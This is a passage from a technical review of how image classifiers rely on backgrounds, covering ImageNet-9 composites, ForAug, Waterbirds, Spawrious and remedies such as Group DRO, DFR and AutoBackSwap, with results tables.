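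Saliency maps may be more useful for making composites than for judging them. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) used them to cut skin lesions out of medical photographs without hand-drawn masks, then replaced the surrounding skin. The masks were rough, with an average overlap of 0.42 with dermatologists' outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on the altered images still cut errors caused by background changes to roughly a quarter of their previous level, with no loss of accuracy on images like the originals.

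Masking works less well when the background has altered the object. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiment, training on the clothing alone helped least against the tint, which also covered the clothing. Scene lighting poses the same problem for rendered signs. Replacing the pixels around a finished rendering would leave the old scene's light on the sign, so a proper test has to render the sign again in the new scene. The six datasets already contain pairs rendered this way, and counting how often a network's prediction changes between the two images of a pair would measure its dependence on the scene, including the lighting.

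## Photographs taken apart and recombined: ImageNet-9 and later tests

A renderer keeps a sign and its scene separate until the last step, so changing the scene is easy. A photograph already combines the two, so someone has to separate them before trying new combinations. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this for thousands of images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. Researchers still use the resulting test set, ImageNet-9.

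### Nine classes and the background gap

ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes, many of them single breeds of dog. Xiao and colleagues merged 370 of these into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each broad class had 5,045 training and 450 test photographs.

They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a program that estimates an object's outline inside a hand-drawn box. To make a background without the object, they removed everything inside the box and filled the hole with repeated copies of the largest strip of the photograph outside it. They avoided filling the hole with a neural network because it might add things it had learned to associate with the rest of the picture, such as an insect in a picture of a flower.

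Each object was then placed on a background from its own class, a random class, or the next class in a fixed order. With the fixed order, all objects of one class had backgrounds from the same wrong class. The *background gap* is a classifier's accuracy on objects with same-class backgrounds minus its accuracy on the same objects with random-class backgrounds.

It may seem more natural to compare the random-class composites with the original photographs, but that would mix two effects. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on all of ImageNet got 96.2% of the original photographs right, 82.3% of the composites with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% of those with random-class backgrounds. The first 13.9 points disappeared although the background still came from the right class. Rough edges from the cutting probably account for some of this loss, and so may the mismatch in light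 and scale between an object and a scene that is not its own. Both kinds of composite have these faults, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely removes them and leaves a gap of 6.0 points. (A fringe of the old background favours the right class in both kinds, so it can narrow the gap but should not widen it.)

The gap was 13 to 22 points for five networks trained on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for five networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain the difference but could not. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones, with the same photographs, reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding photographs barely changed it. Adversarial training did not help either. This suggests that refinement, the corresponding step in Jin and Rinard's method, does little against background shortcuts when the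 training backgrounds still predict the label.

The gap is an average over backgrounds, and the most misleading backgrounds have a much larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect background made the network classify 52% of the objects that were not insects as insects.

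### Training on random pairings

Xiao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each kind of image and tested it on all the others. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Training images | Original photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random-class backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
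| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random-class backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Next-class backgrounds | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |
| Objects on black | 54.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 22.6 |

Training on random pairings made the network less dependent on backgrounds. Compared with the network trained on original photographs, it scored 22.3 points higher on misleading next-class backgrounds and 17.3 points higher on random ones (the figure in the paper's text; the table implies 18.0). Its background gap was practically zero, and it classified only about 15% of images correctly from backgrounds alone. The few points above chance may come from the size of the removed object, which the edited background can still reveal.

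The next-class row shows the risk of deliberately choosing backgrounds that don't match the object. A network trained on consistently mismatched backgrounds learned the mismatch. When shown only a background, it did worse than chance, presumably because it tended to answer with the class one place earlier in the order. The two-class version of Greedy Bias Correction carries the same risk, because the leftover object always has the opposite label.

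The network trained on objects against black backgrounds also did badly, classifying only 54.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, nearly 19 points below the one trained on random pairings. The backgrounds gave no information about the label in either training set, so background clutter in training evidently matters in itself.

Training with randomly paired backgrounds lowered accuracy on original photographs by 12.7 points. Most of that loss apparently came from training on composites, not from ignoring the background. When the composites used same-class backgrounds, which still predicted the label, accuracy fell by 10.9 points, and making the backgrounds random lowered it by only another 1.8. Better composites, or some ordinary photographs among them, might therefore avoid most of the loss.

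The two networks trained on composites also allow an estimate of when the background is worth using. Where the backgrounds come from the right class, the network trained on same-class backgrounds is 3.1 points ahead of the one trained on random pairings. Where they are random, it is 20.2 points behind. If a share s of the pictures in use have backgrounds of the right class and the rest have random ones, it does better overall only when

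3.1 s > 20.2 (1 − s),

that is, when s is above about 87%.

### How many images need their background

Xiao and colleagues estimated that a network trained on original photographs needed the background to classify about 35% of test images correctly. The network classified these images correctly in their original form but got them wrong when the object was placed on a random background. The background alone was enough for the right answer in some of these images, while others required both object and background. In about 3% of test images, the reverse happened and the image's own background misled the network.

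The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the network needed the background whenever it failed on a composite. The same network's accuracy was 32.4 points lower on random-class composites than on original photographs, but 12.2 points of that drop, more than a third, also occurred with same-class backgrounds. The remaining 20.2 points, the background gap, are a safer measure of how much the background's class contributed. The estimate also applies only to this network, and the one trained on random pairings needed the background far less often.

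### The gap in later work

Newer networks have not closed the gap. *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) trained three image encoders of the same size, each with a different training objective, on about 92 million captioned pictures. It then fitted a linear classifier on top of each encoder, using the original ImageNet-9 photographs. The encoders are modest-sized research models, so their scores do not show what the largest current systems can do.

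| Training objective | Original | Same-class | Random-class | Original minus random | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 18.09 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 17.21 | 11.26 |

Kuhn and colleagues measure how much accuracy drops from the original photographs to the composites, and by that measure their own objective, LeVLJEPA, is the least sensitive to backgrounds. Its background gap is level with SigLIP's, because the difference of 0.2 points is only about eight of the 4,050 test images. LeVLJEPA does better on the first measure because it is more accurate on composites in general.

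An accuracy gap is also a net figure, since the errors that a new background corrects offset some of the errors it causes. *DECAF* (You, 2026) instead examines individual pairs of images. It counts a pair as showing reliance on the background if the classifier is right with the same-class background and switching to the random-class background either changes the classifier's answer or lowers the probability it gives the correct class by at least 0.20.

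A background from a "random class" can be anything from nearly suitable to absurd. *How Far Is Too Far?* replaces the random choice with a scale of distance between classes. The final layer of a classifier holds one list of weights per class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar lists. Averaging these similarities over ten classifiers gives a ranking of all other ImageNet classes by their distance from any one class. The experiment pasted objects at every distance from the original into 1,137 scenes, after people had removed the original object with an infilling tool. All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew, with accuracy 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar objects than for the most similar.

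The decline depends on measuring distance the way classifiers do. Distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings or on the wording of the class names gave different curves. Accuracy rose with distance on a minority of backgrounds, which were more often rooms and other human surroundings than natural scenes. The same experiment confirmed that backgrounds alone are informative, since six representative models still chose the correct class out of 1,000 an average of 13.3% of the time when the picture contained no object.

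### Recombining ImageNet during training

Xiao and colleagues made one fixed set of composites, from 45,000 photographs. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, recombine the whole of ImageNet afresh in every epoch. They prepare the parts once:

1. A segmentation system looks for the object named by the label and proposes up to three masks.
2. For each mask, an infilling model removes the object and completes the background.
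3. Six trained classifiers score the results. A good mask gives a cut-out that they recognise and a background from which they cannot tell the class.
4. The program keeps the best mask, but discards the background if infilling made up 80% or more of it. This removes about 10% of the backgrounds.

During training, the program uses each object once per epoch and pairs it with a randomly chosen background. It can choose from all backgrounds, from only those of the same class, or use the object's own. It then sets the object's size based on the objects in the two source photographs, pastes it at a random position and softens its edge.

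Drawing from all backgrounds combines resampling with reuse. Every object gets a new background in each epoch. With about 1.27 million objects and 1.15 million backgrounds, each background is paired with about 1.1 objects per epoch. Over 300 epochs, that could reach about 330 objects, nearly all with different labels. Pairing every object with every background would take about 1.5 trillion composites. Drawing from all backgrounds keeps their overall mix close to ImageNet's and removes only the link between backgrounds and objects.

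It does not disappear completely, because Nauen and colleagues also mix in original photographs, in a proportion that grows during training. A small vision transformer, ViT-S, reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet when trained without composites. At an intermediate stage of the method's development, it reached only 68.7% when trained on composites alone, and adding the original photographs raised this to 81.2%. This gain of 12.5 points is close to the 12.7 points by which random pairing lowered accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, which supports the view that most of that loss came from training only on composites. In a test on TinyImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes, starting with many originals and ending with few gave less than half the benefit of the reverse order.

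Removing the old object produced an even larger gain. When the program pasted objects onto untouched ImageNet photographs, ViT-S reached only 43.0%, and infilled backgrounds raised this by 25.7 points. Jin and Rinard had deliberately left the old object in the background, and it helped. But their signs were nearly as large as the picture, whereas an object pasted onto an ImageNet photograph may be smaller than the one already there. The picture then shows two objects, with nothing to indicate which one the label refers to.

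### What recombination improved

The best settings raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 6.0 points, for a mid-sized transformer trained with only basic distortions such as cropping and flipping. With the heaviest set of standard distortions, the small and mid-sized transformers gained nothing. Some of the largest gains were in networks that had scored below smaller ones trained the same way, so the composites may have helped them mainly by adding variety. After further training on specialised image collections, such as types of aircraft, networks that had started with composites scored up to 7.3 points higher than networks that had not.

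These gains are poor evidence about background shortcuts. On TinyImageNet, ViT-S scored 68.3% without composites, 69.9% with each object on its own infilled background, 75.5% with same-class backgrounds and 77.5% with backgrounds from all classes. Most of the improvement came with same-class backgrounds, which preserve the correlation between background and label. Using backgrounds from all classes, which breaks that correlation, added 2 points on TinyImageNet and 0.7 on the full ImageNet.

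The fall in accuracy when a random background replaces the object's own is a more direct measure of reliance on backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues report it for Corner-Cases, a test set of ImageNet objects pasted onto infilled scenes at fixed sizes and positions. The next table gives the fall in percentage points for centred objects, with ordinary training before the arrow and training with recombination after it. Large objects are half as wide as the picture and small ones a quarter as wide. DeiT-S is the same kind of network as ViT-S but trained with heavier distortions, Swin-S is another transformer, and ResNet-101 is a convolutional network.

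| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Fall, large objects | Fall, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.1 → 81.4 | 15.7 → 9.7 | 30.2 → 26.7 |
| ViT-L | 75.3 → 79.8 | 19.7 → 10.7 | 18.0 → 20.1 |
| DeiT-S | 80.1 → 80.0 | 14.5 → 10.9 | 33.2 → 29.1 |
| Swin-S | 79.4 → 80.6 | 14.7 → 12.5 | 22.9 → 26.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.4 → 80.4 | 17.4 → 15.0 | 27.4 → 27.6 |

DeiT-S became less dependent on the background even though its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not change, so the two effects are separable. For large objects, the drop in accuracy from the objects' own backgrounds to random ones shrank for all ten networks that Nauen and colleagues tested. For small objects, it shrank for four networks, stayed about the same for two and grew for four. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose in every case, but for some networks accuracy on the objects' own backgrounds rose even more. These networks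 still rely heavily on the background when the object is small.

Corner-Cases lacks the control that the background gap provides. Its objects are rectangular cut-outs that include a border of their old surroundings, so a random background also creates a visible seam. A network trained on composites has already learned to handle seams. Nauen and colleagues used their own composites to make a cleaner comparison between same-class backgrounds and backgrounds from all classes, and this gap narrowed for all the transformers.

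Random placement also made most networks less dependent on the object being in the middle of the picture, where ImageNet objects tend to sit. Nauen and colleagues define *centre bias* as the share of accuracy that a network loses, on average, when the object moves to one of the eight outer cells of a three-by-three grid. Centre bias fell from 23.3% to 15.6% for ViT-L and by smaller amounts for most other networks, but rose slightly for DeiT-S, from 18.9% to 19.5%. Accuracy on small objects also improved. A network can therefore score better after recombination because it handles position or size better, as well as because it relies less on the background.

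On TinyImageNet, enlarging the masks to include some of the old background left accuracy stable, while shrinking them, which cuts off parts of the object, lowered it quickly. Stable accuracy does not show that the leftover background is harmless, because a network that relies on it would lose no accuracy if the test images had their usual backgrounds.

The preparation takes about 240 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or 30 hours on a machine with eight. That is roughly twice the computation needed to train one mid-sized transformer, but the parts can be reused in any number of later training runs. Pasting them together during training adds about 1% to the time per step.

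### The hardest pairing of labels

ImageNet-9 and ForAug draw backgrounds at random, so their results average over combinations that may differ greatly in difficulty. Li looked for the worst combination of eight object labels with eight background labels, and asked whether it would also be hard with classifiers and photographs not used in the search.

Li took 40 classifiers trained on ImageNet, with accuracies there from 63% to 89%, sorted them by accuracy and split each pair of neighbours by a coin toss. Twenty classifiers chose the pairing and the other twenty evaluated it. For each of the 64 combinations of object label f and background label b, Li calculated

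e(f, b) = average accuracy of f on b − average accuracy of f on plain grey,

with both averages taken over the choosing classifiers. A pairing gives every object label a different background label, so there are 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 of them. Li added up the eight effects for each and took the pairing with the lowest sum. The baseline was 200 random pairings, which used the same cut-outs and the same backgrounds in the same proportions.

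The lowest of 40,320 noisy sums will look worse than it is, because the search also picks up accidents of the particular photographs. On the photographs used for the search, the evaluating classifiers fell from 49.8% over random pairings to 42.4% on the hardest one. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident only of a fall of at least 1.3 points, less than the 3 points required in advance. Li therefore repeated the test with the same pairing on 1,600 new photographs. This gave the 6.6-point fall mentioned earlier, from 50.3% to 43.7%, with a lower confidence limit of 4.2 points. A third set of photographs, for which Li kept all 20 evaluating classifiers, gave a fall of 7.1 points.

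The figures for the first two sets leave out the classifiers that failed the check described earlier, in which Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings. This check tests the effect of pasting more directly than Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds do, because the scene behind the object stays the same. The check made little difference here, since the images in the hardest pairing and the random ones were edited equally. With all 20 classifiers included, the fall on the second set was 6.5 points.

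Two of the eight combinations account for most of the fall in accuracy. For each label, the table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy on the new photographs was with the label's background from the hardest pairing than with random backgrounds.

| Object | Background | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Building | 22.9 |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 |
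| Horse | Snow | 2.6 |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 |

Airplanes and trucks contribute 70% of the total. When Li removed these two objects and their two backgrounds, the hardest pairing of the remaining labels lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, with a lower limit of 0.6, which was too uncertain to meet the requirement. The full search was not essential either, because the hardest of the 200 random pairings, chosen by the same classifiers, lowered accuracy nearly as much, and the difference was within the sampling error.

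Rarity does not explain which combinations are hard. In Microsoft COCO, the source of Li's photographs, only 2% of the pictures with trucks show the sea, but 37% of those with airplanes show a building. Hardly anyone has seen a car among the clouds, yet this combination was slightly easier than a car on a random background.

The background also mattered more for some labels than for others. Compared with plain grey, the choosing classifiers lost between 4 and 51 points on airplanes, depending on the background, and never more than about 2 on dogs. A background gap averaged over classes can therefore look moderate even when classifiers do badly on one class. Someone who can make only a limited number of composites could measure these differences first and use the most varied backgrounds for the labels most affected.

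## Swapping backgrounds when every training example follows the correlation

Large photograph collections usually include some images that break the correlation between object and background, such as a truck by the sea, and a network can learn from them. A smaller collection may have none, so the background predicts the label as well as the object does. Roder and Schweighofer designed AutoBackSwap to work even then. It needs one extra input, the object's rough location in a few hundred images, which it uses to create the missing combinations of object and background.

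Their main test is Waterbirds, whose training set has four very unequal groups.

| | On land | On water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Roder and Schweighofer trained each method once on all 4,795 images and once without the 240 exceptions (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). The test images always included all four combinations of bird and background.

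### Why reweighting needs exceptions

Several well-known remedies for shortcuts give more weight to the exceptions in the training data. Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds together with one of them, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO). Instead of the average loss over all images, Group DRO minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g),

so only the worst group counts. In practice the program keeps a weight for each group. After each step it multiplies the current group's weight by e raised to a small multiple of the loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A network that goes by the ground has a high loss on the 56 waterbirds on land, so their weight rises. If all four groups had equal weight, each of those 56 images would count about 21 times as much as in ordinary training.

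Without the exceptions, the maximum loss covers only two groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Predicting the bird from the background gives a low loss on both, and reweighting the groups cannot replace the missing images.

Even when some training images break the correlation, group weights matter only if the network does not fit every training image, because otherwise the loss is zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with standard settings and 84.6% with a strong penalty on large network weights. Adding an adjustment that favours small groups raised this to 90.5%. The strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training to 21.3%, because a network that can no longer fit every image stops fitting the rare group first.

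Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a cheaper remedy, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). They train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, and train a new one on a small set with equally large groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. (Their paper lists the four group sizes in the reverse order, which would make landbirds on water the smallest group.)

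DFR works because the network has usually learned to recognize both the bird and the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every image followed the correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they showed it the same kinds of bird on plain grey. They found that the network's class scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. When the two scores favor different classes, the background often outweighs the bird, and retraining the last layer can change how much each counts. But the retraining images must include waterbirds on land, because if they all follow the correlation too, the background still predicts every label.

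Composites can also supply the correlation-breaking images needed to retrain a network's last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on ImageNet-9 composites with backgrounds from random classes. Its accuracy on random backgrounds rose, while its accuracy on the original photographs fell only slightly.

### How AutoBackSwap makes the missing images

AutoBackSwap replaces the exceptions with masks. It works as follows.

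1. A person looks at a few hundred training images under a grid of 16 by 16 patches and marks the patches that contain part of the object.
2. A small network, the *detector*, learns from these marks to estimate for each patch how likely it is to contain the object.
3. The detector processes the whole training set. Patches above a high threshold form the cut-out object, and patches below a low threshold form the background. Doubtful patches go into neither.
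4. An infilling network completes each background.
5. During training, the program draws an object, rotates, rescales and moves it, and pastes it onto a randomly drawn background. The classifier learns from the composite with the ordinary loss.

For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images, 6% of the training set, in a little over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image.

Water cannot serve as a shortcut for "bird" in the detector's training, even though the training images show waterbirds only over water. Each marked image also contains many patches of water without a bird, all marked as background. The marks show which part of the image the label refers to, which the label alone does not.

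Step 3 uses a strict threshold for the object to keep the old background out of the cut-out, and another for the background to keep pieces of the bird out of the background image. If a wing remains at the edge of the hole, an infilling network may fill in the rest of the bird.

### Waterbirds with and without exceptions

The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The first four columns of figures are for a ResNet-50 and the last is for a vision transformer, both pretrained on other photographs. One competing method, from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021), also uses masks, and in this test it had exact masks for every training image.

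| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | Average, with exceptions | Worst group, without | Average, without | Transformer, worst group, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 | 21.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 | 20.4 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 | 20.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 45.5 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 | 89.8 |

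Removing 5% of the images lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy from 90.7% to 15.1%, and both reweighting methods did worse than ordinary training. DFR may have fallen furthest because Kirichenko and colleagues designed its new last layer to drop features that add little. If the background already predicts every label, the layer can drop the bird features.

AutoBackSwap lost less than one point, and its 92.2% was 13.1 points above Chang and colleagues' method. With the transformer, the lead grew to 44.3 points, although Roder and Schweighofer did not retune any of the methods for that network.

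AutoBackSwap's lead is less certain when exceptions are available. Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by average accuracy on validation images, to avoid using information about the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy instead and got 91.4% from Group DRO on the same dataset, 9 points higher than its result in the table. A team that has some exceptions and can identify them could do about as well with DFR or a well-tuned Group DRO as with AutoBackSwap.

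Waterbirds also suits the method unusually well because its test images are composites too. Testing on it therefore cannot show the drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs that Xiao and colleagues found after training only on composites.

### Generated dogs and vehicles

Two other datasets avoid this problem because an image generator produced each picture as a whole. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as desert, snow and beach. A second model captioned each picture, and they kept only pictures whose captions mentioned the important elements, such as a dog.

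Spawrious has two kinds of task. In the *one-to-one* tasks, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its images in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images of every breed show one shared background. In the *many-to-many* tasks, two breeds appear only on one pair of backgrounds during training, and the other two breeds appear only on a different pair. The test swaps these pairs, so the two breeds that appeared on a background in training are always the wrong answers for it in the test.

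Each kind comes in three levels of difficulty. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column shows CLIP, a much larger model trained on pictures and their captions but not on these tasks. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the class name that best matches it.

| Task | Ordinary | Group DRO | DFR | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 79.6 |
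| One-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 45.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 64.5 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 87.2 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 39.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 79.9 |

Group DRO beat ordinary training on all three one-to-one tasks, where the shared background supplies some exceptions to the correlation, and fell 3 to 4 points behind it on all three many-to-many tasks, where there are no exceptions. The Waterbirds results followed the same pattern, although the images are very different.

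AutoBackSwap was not the best method on every task. On the easiest one-to-one task, its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary training, though its average accuracy was higher (95.8% against 93.3%). On the hardest many-to-many task, it was 2.4 points behind Chang and colleagues' method, a gap well within the variation between its own runs. CLIP beat every trained method on three tasks, by 9 to 18 points, which Roder and Schweighofer attribute to the many dog pictures in such a model's training data. CLIP does not solve the problem of background shortcuts in general, since its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a model that can follow written instructions, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when told to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction.

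Scores on Spawrious depend heavily on how carefully the network is trained. On the hard one-to-one task, ordinary training averaged 87.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments but 71.3% in Lynch and colleagues', where the best method reached 80.4%. The level names are also a poor guide to difficulty, since ordinary training did worst on a "medium" task.

For a harder test, Roder and Schweighofer generated Spurious Vehicles, a dataset of 4,096 pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. It has the same many-to-many design, with half of the pictures used for testing. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% with ordinary training, 4.8% with Group DRO and 9.2% with DFR. Random guessing would get 25%, so these networks were choosing the wrong vehicle because of the background. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2%, about the same as Chang and colleagues' 87.5%,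 and 90.1% when it used exact masks instead of its detector's.

The hand-marking has actually been tested only once. For the dogs and vehicles, Roder and Schweighofer took the marks for 400 images from SAM 3, a general segmentation model that finds objects by name, and made them coarser to imitate marking by hand. They point out that someone who already has such masks for the whole dataset doesn't need a detector. The detector is meant for industrial or scientific images that a general model handles badly, but none of the three datasets consists of such images.

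### Which background to draw

Waterbirds has three times as many land backgrounds as water backgrounds, so how the program chooses among them might matter. Roder and Schweighofer compared three rules for choosing.

- **By type:** choose land or water with equal probability, then draw a background of that type. Someone must first record the type of every background.
- **By label:** choose "landbird" or "waterbird" with equal probability, then draw a background from the images with that label. They used this rule in all other experiments, because it needs only the labels.
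- **Any:** draw from all backgrounds with equal probability.

With the last rule, the share of land is 3,554/4,795, or 74%. Drawing by type makes it 50% by design. Drawing by label gives

½ × 3,498/3,682 + ½ × 56/1,113 ≈ ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.05 = 50%.

In every case the program picks the bird independently of the background, so land is as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds. The type of background therefore doesn't predict the label, whether land makes up 50% or 74% of the backgrounds. The rules differ only in how many composites of each kind the network trains on. The table gives the waterbird composites of each kind as a percentage of all composites made from the full dataset, followed by the worst-group accuracies.

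| Rule | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By type | 11.6 | 11.6 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| By label | 11.6 | 11.6 | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| Any | 17.2 | 6.0 | 93.1 | 91.7 |

In the original training set, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images. Under all three rules, the smallest group has at least five times that share, which helps explain why the results are so close. Chance correlations should also be weak, since the program makes new pairs throughout training.

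Roder and Schweighofer see a small but consistent advantage in drawing backgrounds by type. The evidence comes only from the full dataset, where the lead is 0.7 to 0.8 points and the variation between runs is about as large. When no training image breaks the correlation, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so drawing by type is the same as drawing by label.

### Errors in the masks and the infilling

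AutoBackSwap tolerates marking too many patches as bird much better than marking too few. Roder and Schweighofer used the exact outlines that come with Waterbirds to simulate three annotators. The generous one marks a patch if a single pixel belongs to the bird, the moderate one if at least a quarter of the patch does, and the strict one only if the whole patch does. Compared with moderate marks, generous marks lowered worst-group accuracy slightly and strict marks lowered it sharply.

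Masks that are too small damage both the cut-out and the background. The cut-out loses the beak, the feet and the edges of the wings, which are some of the best clues to the kind of bird. Those parts stay in the background, and the infilling may extend them. When a landbird is pasted onto that background, the composite is labeled "landbird" but shows a duck's feet near the landbird's body. Across many such composites, feet and beaks no longer predict the label, so the network learns to ignore them along with the water.

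A mask that is too large includes a fringe of the old background, but the fringe is narrow compared with the new scene around it. Nauen and colleagues also found large masks harmless, though only on test images with their usual backgrounds. In Waterbirds' worst group, the fringe suggests the wrong class, so the small loss there is better evidence that large masks are safe.

The grid must also be fine enough. Grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 patches lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, regardless of how many images were marked. Grids finer than 16 by 16 helped a little, but only when there were enough marked images to train the detector.

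The choice of infilling method made less difference. The infilling network beat the simplest alternatives, such as scrambling nearby pixels into the hole or filling it with the image's average colour, by about 2 points in the worst group. A fixed grey and random noise did worst. Crude filling leaves the old bird's outline visible, as with the jaguars, but the program pastes new birds over it regardless of their label, so the outline does not help the classifier predict the label.

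### Masks from the classifier's own attention

*Decompose-and-Compose*, by Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, takes its masks from a saliency map of an ordinarily trained classifier, so no one has to mark the images. The method hides more and more of each image, starting with the least important pixels, until the loss begins to climb steeply, and keeps what is still visible. It then combines the kept part of one image with the rest of an image that has a different label, and retrains only the last layer. When some training examples broke the correlation, this reached 92.3% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, the same as DFR in the paper's experiments.

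A saliency map does not show whether the important part of an image is the object or the shortcut. The maps mostly highlighted the bird on Waterbirds, but on a dataset that stacks a handwritten digit on top of a picture of a car or truck, they mostly highlighted the digit, which was the shortcut. Noohdani and colleagues try both assumptions and keep the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation images. That choice also requires images that break the correlation, but only in the validation set.

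### Using the masks in the loss

AutoBackSwap uses its masks only to make images. Chang and colleagues also change the loss. For each training image they make one copy with the object on an altered background and another with the object removed and the hole filled. The loss has three terms:

−ln P(label | original) − ln P(label | altered background) − ln(1 − P(label | object removed)).

The last term penalises a network that still predicts the original label after the object is removed. If the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for an image of an empty lake, the term is 3.0. At a probability of 0.5 the term is 0.69, and it falls towards 0 as the probability does.

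With only two classes, a network trained not to label an empty lake as a waterbird must label it as a landbird, so this term rewards the network for learning the old correlation in reverse. Chang and colleagues also tried training the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes, which avoids this side effect but worked poorly against the shortcut. AutoBackSwap avoids the problem by showing the lake behind both kinds of bird, so the lake doesn't help the network tell them apart. This may partly explain its 13-point lead.

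Chang and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds kept birds on unusual backgrounds in the training set. The removal term raised accuracy on unusual pairings from 76.1% to 85.6% and lowered it on usual ones from 98.4% to 95.2%, so the network still favoured the usual pairings. Adding copies with noise backgrounds and a penalty on saliency outside the bird brought accuracy to 90.6% on unusual pairings and 94.8% on usual ones.

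The gains were smaller on wildlife camera photographs, the only images in these experiments with a naturally occurring background problem. Chang and colleagues trained on some camera sites and tested on others, using a score for which 50 is chance. Ordinary training scored 70.2. Swapping in backgrounds from images of other classes scored 70.8, well within the variation between runs, and the best combination of methods scored 74.0. The animals are often small in these photographs, and both lighting and scenery differ between sites, so changing the background alone may leave much of the problem unsolved.

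Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, add a different term to the loss. When a program makes a composite, it knows which pixels came from the object and which did not, and ordinary training throws this information away. For each background pixel, they compute how much the score of the correct class would change if the pixel changed slightly. They square these sensitivities, add them up and multiply the sum by a constant:

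total loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ (sensitivity to each background pixel)².

The images were made with ALIA, which uses an image generator to repaint a picture's surroundings according to a written prompt. The pixels that changed most in the repainting were treated as background.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 62.2% average accuracy, ALIA's images raised this to 71.4%, and the penalty raised it to 80.7%. The 62.2% is close to the 68.4% that Roder and Schweighofer measured without exceptions to the correlation, so this training set may have had few or none. If so, AutoBackSwap did much better, at 95.1%, though the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

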